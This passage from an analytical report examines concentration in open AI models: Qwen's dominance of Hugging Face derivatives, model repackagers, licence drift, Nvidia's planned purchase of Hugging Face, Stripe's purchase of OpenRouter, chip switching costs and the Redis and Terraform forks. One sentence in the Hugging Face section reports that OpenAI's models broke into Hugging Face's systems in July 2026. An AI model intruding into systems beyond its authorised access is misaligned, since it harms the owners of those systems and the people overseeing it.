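The effective number of 150 is high partly because it treats every model as a separate parent, and Qwen alone has published hundreds of models. Counting by developer would give a much smaller number, and so would counting only language models, because the snapshot also includes image generators, speech models and classifiers.

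### From Llama to Qwen

Lambert and Brand group language models by developer and count the new derivatives of each group's models every month. The share built on Meta's models rose from 25% in November 2023 to a peak of 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share built on European models, mostly Mistral's, fell from 58% to 4% over the same period.

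Qwen's share alone puts the HHI for new derivatives in February 2026 at 0.48 or more, about the same as for two developers with equal shares. That month may have been unusual, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025, in which Qwen had at least 40% and grew slowly, while Meta and Google had about 10% each.

It is also unclear when Qwen took the lead. Lambert and Brand write that it became the main choice as early as June 2024, but that is the month with the spam, and they also say Meta led in the second half of that year. Qwen's lasting rise probably began with Qwen2.5, released in September 2024.

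Chinese developers' models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and all the others besides Qwen accounted for only about 1% of new derivatives. DeepSeek has nearly half of the downloads among the largest language models, so many people use its models without adapting them. Fine-tuning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes expensive hardware, while a hobbyist can fine-tune a small Qwen model on one graphics card. Derivative counts therefore favour developers who publish small models and are a poor measure of who is ahead at the largest sizes.

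The 69% also applies to a narrow group of models. According to Constellation Research, which quotes the summer report, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Over the same period, Hugging Face's collection grew by about 2,500 models a day, so Qwen derivatives made up at most about 8% of new models. Most of the rest have no stated parent, descend from models outside Lambert and Brand's list, or do something other than generate text.

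### Five totals for Qwen

Published totals for Qwen derivatives in 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000. Hugging Face gave two in its spring report, and Constellation Research quotes a third from the summer report. Fortune (2026) reports a figure that Alibaba emailed, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) gives one from the autumn report.

| Total | Published in 2026 | What it covers |
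| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 113,000 | 17 March | Derivatives of the Qwen family |
| More than 200,000 | 17 March | Every model with a Qwen tag |
| 151,448 | 14 August | Qwen-based derivatives |
| More than 300,000 | 15 August | Alibaba's figure for derivatives in Qwen's "ecosystem", with no stated rule |
| More than 170,000 | 30 November | Models built on Qwen |

The 113,000, 151,448 and 170,000 figures look like one series. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, a total of 151,448 at the end of July would have reached about 173,000 to 177,000 by the end of November, which fits "more than 170,000". At the same rate, the 38,000 derivatives between the first two figures would have taken six to seven months to add, so the 113,000 figure probably dates from around January, even though Hugging Face published it in March.

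The other two totals must be based on broader rules. A model can have a Qwen tag without naming a Qwen model as its parent, for example because it shares Qwen's architecture. In March the broad count was about 1.8 times the narrow one. The same ratio in August would give about 270,000, so Alibaba's figure is plausible if the company uses a similar rule and adds some models from elsewhere, such as its own hub, ModelScope. The figure shouldn't be compared with the 82,506 derivatives the summer report gives for Google, which were presumably counted under the narrower rule.

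Under the narrower rule, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama, so Meta had about 58,000, including about 32,000 from Llama. If Qwen's total includes the 28,531 GGUF conversions, they make up 19% of it. Without them, Qwen would still have about 123,000, well ahead of Google even if none of Google's derivatives are conversions.

### The repackagers

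In the year to August 2025, three intermediaries received over 22% of downloads of models created that year, according to Longpre and colleagues. Their table of leading accounts implies a slightly higher share.

| Account | Who uses its files | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lmstudio-community | People running language models in the desktop program LM Studio | 16.4% |
| comfy | People making images and video with the program ComfyUI | 5.4% |
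| mlx-community | Owners of Apple computers | 2.6% |

Intermediaries have grown partly because models have become larger. Among the models that Longpre and colleagues' annotators examined, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. The growth was therefore in making models easier to run, not in combining them. One of comfy's repositories, a repackaged copy of the Chinese video generator Wan 2.1, accounted for 1.2% of all downloads on the hub in the year to August 2025.

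An intermediary decides which models to convert, how soon after release, and how heavily to compress them. Too much compression makes a model less accurate, and users may blame the original developer. Longpre and colleagues compare intermediaries to cloud providers. The comparison seems right in that both stand between developers and users, but a cloud provider owns data centres that cost billions, while anyone with a suitable computer and free software can repeat most conversions. The thousands of GGUF versions of Qwen models suggest that many people do. lmstudio-community probably leads more because LM Studio directs its users to the account's files than because of any rare skill.

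Developers also build on models republished by some intermediaries. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and copies prepared for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to the summer report. Many of its models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Someone who fine-tunes one of these may name Unsloth's copy as the base, and if a count uses only the immediate base model, the derivative will be attributed to Unsloth instead of Alibaba.

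### Five accounts or one base model

Consider a hypothetical hub with five models and 100 downloads. Northlab trained the only original.

| Account | Model | Declared parent | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northlab | Original language model | None | 10 |
| Repack | Compressed version | Northlab's model | 30 |
| Mina | Fine-tune for legal questions | Northlab's model | 20 |
| Otto | Fine-tune for Dutch contracts | Mina's model | 20 |
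| Petra | Compressed version | Otto's model | 20 |

Besides the uploader and the developer of the original base model, an analyst can credit the developer of the direct parent.

| Credit goes to | Holders | Largest share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uploader | 5 | Repack, 30% | 0.22 |
| Direct parent | 3 | Northlab, 60% | 0.44 |
| Original base model | 1 | Northlab, 100% | 1.00 |
| Original base model, if Mina's tag is missing | 2 | Mina, 60% | 0.52 |

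Grouping models by uploader makes the hub look fairly open and puts Northlab last, but grouping them by original base model credits everything to Northlab. One missing tag would also change the second result completely. If Mina forgets to name her base model, the trail from Otto's and Petra's models stops at hers, and Mina, a hobbyist, appears to be the leading developer. Missing tags near the top of a tree cause the largest errors because every model descended from the untagged one is also credited to the wrong developer.

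If someone breaks into Repack's account and replaces its files, 30% of downloads are at risk. A serious error in Northlab's training data could affect all five models. Crediting direct parents mainly helps find models like Mina's, which two others depend on but hardly anyone would list among the leading base models.

The choice can change real rankings too. The table that lmstudio-community leads credits uploaders, since that account trains no base models and would otherwise lose nearly all its downloads to the original developers. Longpre and colleagues' charts of developers' shares over time credit the developers of base models instead. Readers who combine the two could easily think an account had gained or lost users when only the method had changed.

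### What a derivative inherits

A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's architecture, way of splitting text into tokens, and most of what the parent learned. It also tends to behave like the parent on subjects the new training data don't cover. Mina's legal model will probably answer questions about medicine or politics much as Northlab's does, and refuse the same ones. Compressed versions stay even closer to the parent, with small differences from rounding.

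Models can also inherit flaws from the models they build on. If Northlab's model gives wrong doses for a drug, Mina has no reason to test for that, and training on her legal texts is unlikely to correct it. Five models with a common ancestor can therefore fail on the same question, so a company gains less than it expects from checking one model's answers against another's if both have the same base. But a shared base doesn't guarantee a shared flaw, because heavy further training can remove old faults or add new ones. An analyst can use a family tree to decide which models to test for a flaw, but still has to test them to find out which ones have it.

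Repairs spread less easily. When developers fix a bug in a software library, people whose programs use it can often install the new version without changing their own code. When Northlab publishes a corrected model, Mina has to repeat her fine-tuning on it and check the results, and Otto has to wait for Mina or start again from Northlab's version. Many people won't bother, so faults may persist for years after the original developer has fixed them.

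The weights don't include any filter that Northlab runs on its own website, outside the model. Northlab also doesn't control Mina's copy, so she decides what to add, whom to serve and whether to change the base in her next version.

### Licences and documentation down the line

Licence terms ought to follow a model to its derivatives, but derivatives often list a different licence. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. They ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one. The first eight licences all restrict how people may use a model, and they include those for Google's Gemma and several versions of Llama. Permissive licences come later.

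Changing a model's licence label doesn't necessarily change anyone's rights. Gemma's licence required anyone who shared a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which also banned some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Yet uploaders who replaced that licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans. They generally can't cancel Google's terms by choosing another label, so a company that trusts the label may be breaking conditions it has never seen. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, which 凤凰网 lists among this autumn's releases, avoids the problem because Meta itself chose the Apache licence.

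Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could explain some of the pattern just as well, particularly if training software fills in a default licence. Also, not every licence change is a breach. Moving from MIT to Apache 2.0 counts as a change, although both licences allow almost any use.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card does little harm if it links to a good one for the parent, but Petra's users would have to go back through Otto and Mina to find out what Northlab disclosed about its training data.

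The labels also show that the derivative has a different task from its parent in 23% of pairs. Derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. The growing number of Chinese models has not produced a similar drift towards Chinese. Siblings' labels resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's, perhaps because people who adapt models use the same few tools. These comparisons use only the labels uploaders wrote, and a model labelled "English" may still answer well in Chinese.

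### American models with Chinese parents

According to The AI Wire's coverage of the summer report, most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models. In almost every month of that period, the largest open model from a Chinese developer was bigger than any from an American one. The largest of these Chinese models had 2.78 trillion parameters.

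This is a count of releases, so a lightly converted copy counts as much as a model that took months of further training. AMD and Nvidia published the most new open models in the period, more than 200 each, partly to show what their chips can do. A chip maker that converts a Chinese model to run faster on its own hardware adds an American release above 100 billion parameters to the count, even if it doesn't plan to depend on that model. If most of the releases are conversions, the finding mainly reflects which large models American companies consider worth supporting. A breakdown into conversions and fine-tunes would show whether that is the case.

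American developers also train large open models from scratch, such as OpenAI's very popular GPT-OSS 120B. Lambert and Brand found that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did about as well compared with other models of its size. So the fact that most releases are based on Chinese models doesn't mean that most users of American models rely on Chinese ones.

The finding still matters for counting models by country, because a ranking by uploader would credit an American adaptation of a Chinese model to the United States, while a ranking by base model would credit it to China. Hugging Face's spring report took the second approach for 2025 and found that most trending new models were Chinese or derived from Chinese ones. The balance may have shifted since August, because Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection released prominent open models in the autumn, but the count of large American releases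 doesn't cover those months.

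## Checking the platforms and chips everyone shares

Counting model developers does not reveal the risks of relying on a shared platform or chip supplier. Suppose a publisher uses five open models from five developers to sort, translate and summarise articles, and rents computing power from three cloud companies to run them. It divides its work fairly evenly among the developers' models and among the cloud companies. But its programs download all five models from Hugging Face whenever they start on a new machine, and all three cloud companies run them on Nvidia chips. An outage at Hugging Face would stop the publisher from adding machines, and a shortage of Nvidia chips could raise all three cloud bills at once.

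### Going through the steps

An analyst can look for such dependencies by following a model from the user's first search to its first answer. At each step, the analyst notes how many suppliers the user has now and how many others could take over within a fixed time, such as a week. For the publisher, the results might look like this:

| Step | Suppliers now | Others that could take over within a week |
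| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a model | 1 (Hugging Face) | Several, including ModelScope and developers' own websites |
| Fetch the files | 1 (Hugging Face) | ModelScope for three of the five models, nobody for the other two |
| Adapt the model | 1 set of tools (PyTorch and Transformers) | Not urgent, because the installed version keeps working |
| Run it: cloud company | 3 | Dozens |
| Run it: chip maker | 1 (Nvidia) | None, because the publisher has never tested its programs on other chips |

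The time limit matters because a user can replace almost any supplier eventually. With six months to prepare, the publisher could probably move to AMD's chips. It could fix the problem with the other two models in an afternoon by saving a copy of the files.

The analyst should also check who owns each supplier, since one company may serve several steps. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about cloud companies that favour their own AI products through pricing or access to chips. A user who gets both the model and the machine from such a company has only one supplier.

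Staff can rarely list every service their software contacts, so it is better to cut a service off in a test system and see what fails. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` does this for Hugging Face by making its Python library use only files already on the machine.

### What Hugging Face could change

Hugging Face appears at more steps than any other company in the publisher's table. It runs the search page and the trending list, stores the files, maintains Transformers and rents out machines to run models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it. Hugging Face also counts the downloads, so researchers who study concentration depend on it too.

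A change of terms would affect some users far more than others. If Hugging Face charged for storage, a developer with three models would hardly notice, but the volunteers who publish thousands of compressed versions might stop. Many people who run models at home would then have to compress the models themselves.

Changes to the ranking are harder for outsiders to detect. In the Pólya's urn example, two identical models start with one download each. If the hub features one of them on its front page and it gets nine extra downloads at the start, its expected long-run share rises from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. The true effect is surely smaller, because real models differ in quality and users compare them. The same nine downloads would make almost no difference to a model that already had a million, so the hub's choices matter most for new models.

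Hugging Face can also remove a model or refuse to serve a country. Anyone who already has the files keeps them, but new users have to look elsewhere. A government might force the company to do this. Nvidia has warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin are a risk to the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order to take down Qwen would apply to it with or without Nvidia.

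Users who rely on one host also rely on its security. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) calls the incident a major wake-up call for the industry.

Competing chip makers have so far shared ownership of Hugging Face. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed its latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), and Nvidia was an earlier investor. Rivals with small stakes in the same supplier all want it to stay neutral, but their stakes are too small to give any of them much power to insist on it.

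### Nvidia's agreement to buy the company

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and the rest would go toward shares meant to keep employees from leaving. The deal had not closed by 4 December. It still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies were aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

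Estrada (2026) calculates that the $12.93 billion price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Even a 5% annual return on that price would require a yearly profit of about $650 million, more than four times that revenue. Nvidia must therefore expect Hugging Face to grow very fast or to benefit the rest of Nvidia's business.

Good open models could benefit both Nvidia and users. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and some of them are designing their own chips. If good open models are cheap and easy to find, thousands of smaller companies can run AI themselves, and most will need chips.

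Nvidia could also gain by steering those companies away from AMD. It has made promises about both models and chips, but it gives up much less by keeping the ones about models, because it sells chips whether people run Qwen or Llama. It loses a sale each time Hugging Face helps someone run a model on a rival's chip. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks executives' promises, reports that three of the four promises are in Nvidia's official filing and that the fourth comes only from its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

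| Promise | Where Nvidia made it | How it could keep the promise and still favour itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The platform stays open to the whole AI ecosystem | Filing and Huang's post | Show its own models higher in search results |
| People can upload and download what they choose | Filing and Huang's post | Offer faster downloads to its own customers |
| Other makers' chips stay supported | Filing and Huang's post | Prepare new models for its own chips first and for AMD's a month later |
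| Nobody has to use Nvidia's chips | Huang's post | Make its chips the default choice |

The last column is speculation about what the wording allows. Nvidia has a reason to be careful, because developers who felt pushed towards its products might leave, taking much of what Nvidia is paying for with them. But Huang's post gives no end date, no measure of equal treatment and no penalty for breaking the promises. A regulator could add all three by making the promises a condition of approval.

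Huang's personal promise was the only one missing from the filing, and events in November showed how much it depended on him. He left his post as chief executive on 12 November. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy without him, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, publicly restated his own commitment to open source. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he returned to work on 1 December.

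Nvidia would gain information even if it kept all its promises. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would see which models and designs were gaining users weeks before the press did. Unlike the public counts, Hugging Face's internal records also show which downloads are repeats, and AMD would not have those records when planning its next chip.

### The objections and the reviews

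The US Justice Department is looking into whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells its chips, including whether it pressured buyers.

HHI doesn't help assess this purchase. Nvidia is not a significant rival to Hugging Face in hosting other people's models, so the index for model hosting stays almost unchanged and the presumption of harm for mergers between competitors doesn't apply. Officials instead have to ask whether the merged company could put other chip makers at a disadvantage and whether it would profit from doing so. It clearly could disadvantage them, since Hugging Face maintains both the hub and a library that most open models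 use. Whether it would profit depends on how many users would buy Nvidia's chips as a result and how many would leave the hub.

It is unclear who in Europe can review the deal. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in turnover within the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is less than that. In 2024, the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli company whose software manages work on AI chips, even though Run:ai also fell below the threshold. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to do so, and Bologa expects a court ruling in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may have no easy way to review the Hugging Face deal.

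Ten civil society organisations have written to European competition authorities demanding an investigation. They argue that Europe could reduce its dependence on a few companies' models but become dependent on one company's chips. A coalition of such groups made a similar argument about Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai. It warned in ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024) that Nvidia would use the software as another way to protect its chip business from competition. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions, a decision ARTICLE 19 regretted in *European Commission*. The groups have a stronger case this time, because far more developers rely on Hugging Face than ever relied on Run:ai.

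### Stripe and OpenRouter

The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, the service behind the token rankings. OpenRouter (2026) announced the deal on 19 August and expected it to close within weeks, but neither company seems to have confirmed the closing since. They did not disclose the price, which the New York Times reported as $7.5 billion and Axios as more than $8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). Even the lower figure is nearly six times the $1.3 billion at which investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter a few months earlier (Fortune, 2026, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*).

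OpenRouter handles more than 10 trillion tokens a day and offers over 400 models. When several companies host the same open model, OpenRouter's software can choose which of them gets a request, so a small change in how it chooses could move a lot of business. OpenRouter promises that it will make these choices only in the user's interest and that no parent company will change this.

That promise is easier to believe than Nvidia's promise about chips, because Stripe sells payment services and has no chip or leading model of its own to favour. It may still want to please AI companies that are also its customers. Programmers can also leave OpenRouter easily, usually by changing an address and a key to send the same requests straight to a model's host or to a competing service. *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that the business could become a commodity,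 bought from whoever is cheapest.

The two purchases together could make it harder for researchers to track which open models people use. The two main public records of this are Hugging Face's download counts and OpenRouter's token counts. Each company publishes its counts voluntarily, and a new owner could delay them, charge for them or stop publishing them.

### Models from chip makers

Nvidia and AMD also publish many open models, and each released more than 200 in the first seven months of 2026. Nvidia had released more than 500 in total by September, so perhaps two-fifths of them were less than a year old. Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. He can't mean by number of repositories, since some hobbyists who convert models in bulk have published thousands.

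Many of the chip makers' releases are other developers' models, converted to a format that suits the chip maker's hardware. Nvidia's recent chips, for example, can calculate directly with parameters stored in a format called NVFP4. It uses 4 bits for each parameter plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, for an average of 4.5 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 39 gigabytes in this format, instead of 140 at the usual 16 bits. AMD's recent chips work directly with MXFP4, a similar format that several chip makers agreed on. It shares each scaling factor among 32 parameters, so it averages 4.25 bits per parameter and the same model takes up about 37 gigabytes.

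Other chips may still be able to run an NVFP4 model if the software converts the numbers during the calculation. This preserves most of the memory saving but usually loses much of the speed gain. The original model remains available to everyone when a chip maker releases its own version. However, the fastest way to run a new model may work properly on only one maker's chips, and price comparisons will favour whichever maker adapted the model first.

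Nvidia has also pursued deals with companies that train open models. It reached a $6 billion agreement with the model developer Poolside in August, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. Stan reports that Nvidia was also discussing a takeover of Reflection or a larger investment in it. If Nvidia completed these deals and the Hugging Face purchase, one company could train a model, host it, publish the fastest version and make the chip it runs on.

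### The cost of leaving Nvidia's chips

A model's weights are only numbers, so they aren't tied to a particular chip. But running the model depends on kernels, small programs that carry out steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers on a particular kind of chip. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, is proprietary and works only with Nvidia's chips.

Most people write PyTorch instructions, not kernels. PyTorch picks a suitable kernel for the chip, so a program that uses only ordinary PyTorch instructions often runs on an AMD chip with few changes. Moving to AMD is harder when a developer has written special CUDA kernels to make a model faster, or when a company relies on a tool that its makers have tested only on Nvidia's chips. Somebody then has to rewrite those parts, check that the answers are still right, and find out why the new version is slower.

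The cost of moving to another maker's chips is about the same for large and small users, but the savings depend on how much computing each buys. Suppose the move takes $300,000 of engineers' time and cuts the computing bill by 30%.

| Yearly bill | Yearly saving | Time to recover $300,000 | Time to recover $15,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $3 million | About five weeks | Two days |
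| $100,000 | $30,000 | Ten years | Six months |

It makes sense for the larger company to switch chips, but the smaller one would still be paying for the switch when its new chips became obsolete. This fits Nvidia's position, since its biggest customers are the ones developing alternatives. The smaller companies that Ellerbroek expects Nvidia to pursue would find it harder to leave.

The last column shows why support in shared software matters. If AMD's engineers and vLLM's maintainers adapt the software once, each user only has to test it, which might cost $15,000 instead of $300,000. AMD has made this easier by modelling its ROCm platform closely on CUDA. AI2 trained its first OLMo model twice, once on Nvidia chips and once on AMD chips in LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and the two versions performed almost equally well. But AI2 has expert engineers, so its experience is weak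 evidence of how long an ordinary company would need.

Chinese chips matter because US export rules have repeatedly limited which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so Alibaba and DeepSeek need their models to run on chips from Huawei or Cambricon. Huawei has its own counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, and a plug-in that connects it to PyTorch. As the shared projects add more support for Chinese chips, a new restriction on Nvidia could do less to slow the developers whose models now lead the download rankings. Few users outside China can easily get these chips, so their added bargaining power comes mostly from AMD.

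Using a second chip supplier also doesn't remove every shared risk. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD. A publisher that used both would be safer from a price rise by Nvidia but just as exposed to an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan.

### Other hosts, private copies and public computers

ModelScope is the most complete substitute for Hugging Face. It has been popular in China for years, partly because Hugging Face has been hard to reach from there since 2023, which shows that a large community can manage with another hub. But ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, which also makes Qwen. Someone who moved there to avoid a chip maker's influence would instead rely on the leading model developer, which is subject to Chinese law. Using both hubs is safer than choosing one, as long as both have the needed models.

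Switching to a mirror, a website that passes on another site's files, takes even less effort. Setting `HF_ENDPOINT` points Hugging Face's Python library to a different address, and existing programs work as before. Some mirrors fetch each file from Hugging Face only when somebody requests it. These mirrors help where a network blocks the main site, but they can't supply a file that Hugging Face has deleted or replace the site during a long outage. Doing either requires a mirror with its own full copies.

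Storing full copies of the models people use would not be very expensive. If the 44,000 or so models that account for nearly all downloads averaged 20 gigabytes each, they would take up 880 terabytes, which fits on about 37 hard disks of 24 terabytes. A university or national library could afford that and a backup set. Serving the files to millions of people or keeping up with new releases would cost far more.

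Peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent spread the cost of serving files, because everyone who downloads one passes pieces of it to others. Mistral released its first model this way in 2023. Popular models download quickly, but an old model disappears once the last person with a copy goes offline. Users also need to know that a stranger's copy is genuine. They can compute its hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and compare it with the hash from the original developer:

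`sha256sum model.safetensors`

Comparing hashes works only if someone recorded the correct hash before the original page disappeared. A user who saves the weights, hash, licence and model card can keep using the model and share it without a hub.

Anyone can copy Hugging Face's files and model cards, but not its 18 million accounts or users' habit of looking there first. New developers would still want to publish where the users are. These copies therefore protect people who already know which model they want much better than they protect new developers trying to get noticed.

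Public computers ease the shortage of machines, but not of hosts. Researchers who win time on a national supercomputer don't have to rent from a cloud company, and volunteers trained BLOOM this way. The state then decides who gets access, usually by judging written proposals. That process suits a planned training run better than a service that has to answer customers all day. Most of these machines also use Nvidia or AMD chips. A government that wanted to reduce dependence on one maker could buy chips from several and pay engineers to keep PyTorch and vLLM working well on all of them. That engineering work would also help companies that never use the public machines.

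## Judging whether concentration gives control

A leading developer has control over users only if they would have to accept a decision they disliked. To find out, an analyst can imagine that the leader tightens its licence, raises its price or stops work tomorrow, and then ask three questions:

- Can users keep what they already have?
- Can they switch to something else?
- Can they, or somebody else, continue the work without the leader?

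The cost of switching limits what a leader can demand. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for a hosted model and plans to use it for three years. A rival offers an equally good model at the same price, but switching would cost $30,000. The leader can raise its price by almost $10,000 a year before the company would save money by switching. That limit is the same whether the leader has 20% of the market or 90%, as long as the rival stays in business and keeps its own price down. If every rival might raise its price too, users are protected only when somebody can continue developing the software or model independently.

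| | Keep | Switch | Continue without the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Yes, the last open version | Often easy if a compatible fork exists | Yes, if someone pays people to learn and maintain it |
| Weights | Yes, if the user has saved them and the licence allows it | Usually, after testing and perhaps repeating a fine-tune | Others can adapt the model, but rarely rebuild it |
| The next model | No, because it doesn't exist yet | Only to another developer's next model | Only with data, skills and money for a training run |

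### Two forks after licence changes

Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, sets up rented servers and networks from a written description. Redis, owned by a company of the same name, is a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. Both companies replaced an open-source licence with one that restricted competitors. Earlier versions stayed open, so developers could copy them and continue developing the copies. They announced OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, 15 days after HashiCorp's change, and Valkey, a fork of Redis, eight days after Redis's.

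In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) traced the employers of regular contributors to both pairs of projects, counting anyone with at least five commits in the period as regular. The last two rows of the table are calculated from her counts.

| | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence change | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Regular outsiders' share of the original's commits, year before | 1% | 54% |
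| Fork's regular contributors | 31 people, 11 organisations (first year) | 29 people, 10 companies (first six months) |
| How many had worked on the original | None | 18 |
| Largest employer's share of their commits | Spacelift, 61% | Amazon, 34% |
| Effective number of employers | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Valkey started with people who already knew the code. Two of the five people who maintained Redis before its licence change, employed by Amazon and Alibaba, helped to found Valkey, as one of them recalls in Intel's *When You Have to Fork a Project*. In the six months after the change, nobody outside Redis's own staff made five or more commits to Redis. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, reports a smaller loss, 9 of 24 contributors, but probably counts Redis's staff among the 24.

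OpenTofu's developers had to learn Terraform from scratch. This is encouraging for users of other projects run by one company, because it means a fork can survive without any of the original developers. But HashiCorp's contributions did not fall either. Its regular developers made 1,620 commits in the year after the license change, up from 971 the year before.

Most of the funders of both forks were companies with a business to protect. According to TechTarget, OpenTofu's maintainers came mainly from Spacelift and Env0, two of the competitors that HashiCorp's new terms targeted. The Redis fork's backers included Amazon, Google and Alibaba, which sell cloud services, and Redis had complained that cloud providers were profiting from its work. As with the chip makers and PyTorch, the companies most exposed to one owner's decisions had the strongest reason to pay for an alternative.

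A third fork, Redict, had no such companies behind it. Drew DeVault started it from the same version of Redis, in the same month as Valkey. He chose a copyleft licence, which requires people who distribute altered versions to share them on the same terms, and hoped that a community would gather around the project. He ended it in November 2026, explaining that Valkey's success and Redis's return to an open licence had left too few contributors, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026). Redict had the same right to the code as Valkey but lacked its paid developers, which may explain why it failed, though the licence may also have put companies off.

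### Who uses the forks

Both forks have plenty of users, but it is hard to say how many people left the originals. OpenTofu runs its own registry of add-ons because HashiCorp barred it from Terraform's. On its busiest day in July 2024, the registry received just under 1.8 million requests. Scalr's *How OpenTofu's Community-First Approach is Reshaping Infrastructure as Code* later reported 10 million a day, and CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the project, counts more than 10 million downloads from GitHub. Automated systems make many such requests, as they do on Hugging Face, and none of these sources gives a comparable figure for Terraform.

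The Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead* reports that the packaged version of Valkey, a fork of Redis, had over five million downloads in its first year. But when the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow (2025) surveyed its users, 23.5% wanted to work with Redis in the coming year and only 4.9% with Valkey. Among people who had tried Valkey, 65% wanted to continue using it, compared with 55% for Redis. A fork can therefore work well for years while most people stay with the better-known original.

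Switching is easy once a user decides to do it. A Redict user can move to Valkey by replacing one package and moving a settings file. Large organisations need longer. Cloud.gov, which hosts software for US government agencies, is replacing Redis with Valkey. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reported that existing users would have to migrate by 15 January 2027, eight weeks after the article appeared.

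Redis adopted an open-source licence again about a year after abandoning one. The Valkey fork was probably part of the reason, although Redis may also have wanted to win back goodwill. DeVault still advises against returning to Redis, because its contributor licence agreement could let it change the licence again. Valkey's contributors have more protection because the Linux Foundation owns the trademark, so a restricted product built from their code couldn't use the Valkey name.

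The fork also has a leading company. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) counts 30 contributors from Amazon, far more than from any other identified employer. Valkey has had slightly more commits than Redis in nearly every month, whereas most forks fade soon after they begin. Amazon's withdrawal would hurt Valkey, but several other companies have people who know the code, though they may be short of time. Pham (2026), in *ValkeyConf 2026*, reports about twice as many proposed changes in 2026, helped by AI tools, but the maintainers' time for reviewing them has not grown to match.

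OpenTofu and Valkey are also successful forks. Foster found about 18 projects whose owners had dropped open-source licences since 2018. Only five had a fork that lasted, and those five resulted from decisions by three companies. Users of some of the other projects may not have minded the new terms. Still, the right to fork gives much weaker protection when no well-funded company needs the program.

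### A saved copy gets old

A developer can't recall a saved copy of a model but can sometimes revoke the right to use it. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper on public funding for AI, points out that Llama's licence has explicit terms for revoking it. A business that depends on a saved copy should therefore also check the model's licence.

The larger problem is that the copy stays the same while newer models improve. Mozilla estimates that the length of task an open model can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, the best open model a year from now would handle tasks about eight times as long as today's best can (2^(12/3.9) ≈ 8.4). A programmer who relies on a coding agent would notice the difference within months, while someone running a website that uses a small classifier to screen pictures might not notice it for years.

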